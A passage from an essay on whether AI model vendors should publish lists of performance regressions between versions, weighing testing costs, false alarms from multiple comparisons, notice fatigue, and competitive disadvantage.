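Vendors have good reasons not to promise a full list of changes. Customers use a general model for thousands of purposes, and nobody can test them all. Detecting a three-point drop in accuracy on one kind of task takes about 430 questions if both versions answer the same ones. If an expert needs 12 minutes to establish the right answer to each, the work takes 86 hours. For 1,000 kinds of task, it takes 86,000 hours, or about 43 people working for a year. The vendor could reuse the questions for later versions, but only if it kept them out of the training data and updated answers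 that had gone out of date, for example after a change in tax law.

Testing more tasks also creates more false alarms. If a vendor tested 1,000 kinds of task on which performance hadn't changed, using the usual 5% threshold, about 25 would appear to have got worse by chance. Publishing all 25 would lead users to recheck tasks for no reason. Repeating the test with new questions would usually leave one false alarm or none, but would add to the cost.

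These costs are a good reason to test fewer tasks, but not to hide the results. A vendor can choose the most common and most dangerous uses to test before it sees any scores, as the FDA expects manufacturers to do, and state which uses it left out.

Another objection is that people don't read long notices. The follow-up experiment by Kloft and colleagues suggests that people can read even a single warning carelessly, and a notice covering hundreds of tasks would be even easier to skim. The vendor could put the full results on a separate page and show the database warning only when someone asks for a database change. Cabrera and colleagues placed their notes this way, though with little clear benefit.

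The hardest objection to answer is that admitting weaknesses may reduce sales. If one vendor lists its regressions and a rival doesn't, customers may conclude that the rival's model has none. There is little evidence on the size of this effect. In Cabrera and colleagues' study, notes about an AI's weak spots didn't significantly reduce people's willingness to use it again, but participants had no rival product to choose. A rule that applied to every vendor would remove most of the disadvantage if they all had to report on the same tasks. Otherwise, a vendor could keep its list short by testing only where it expected to do well.
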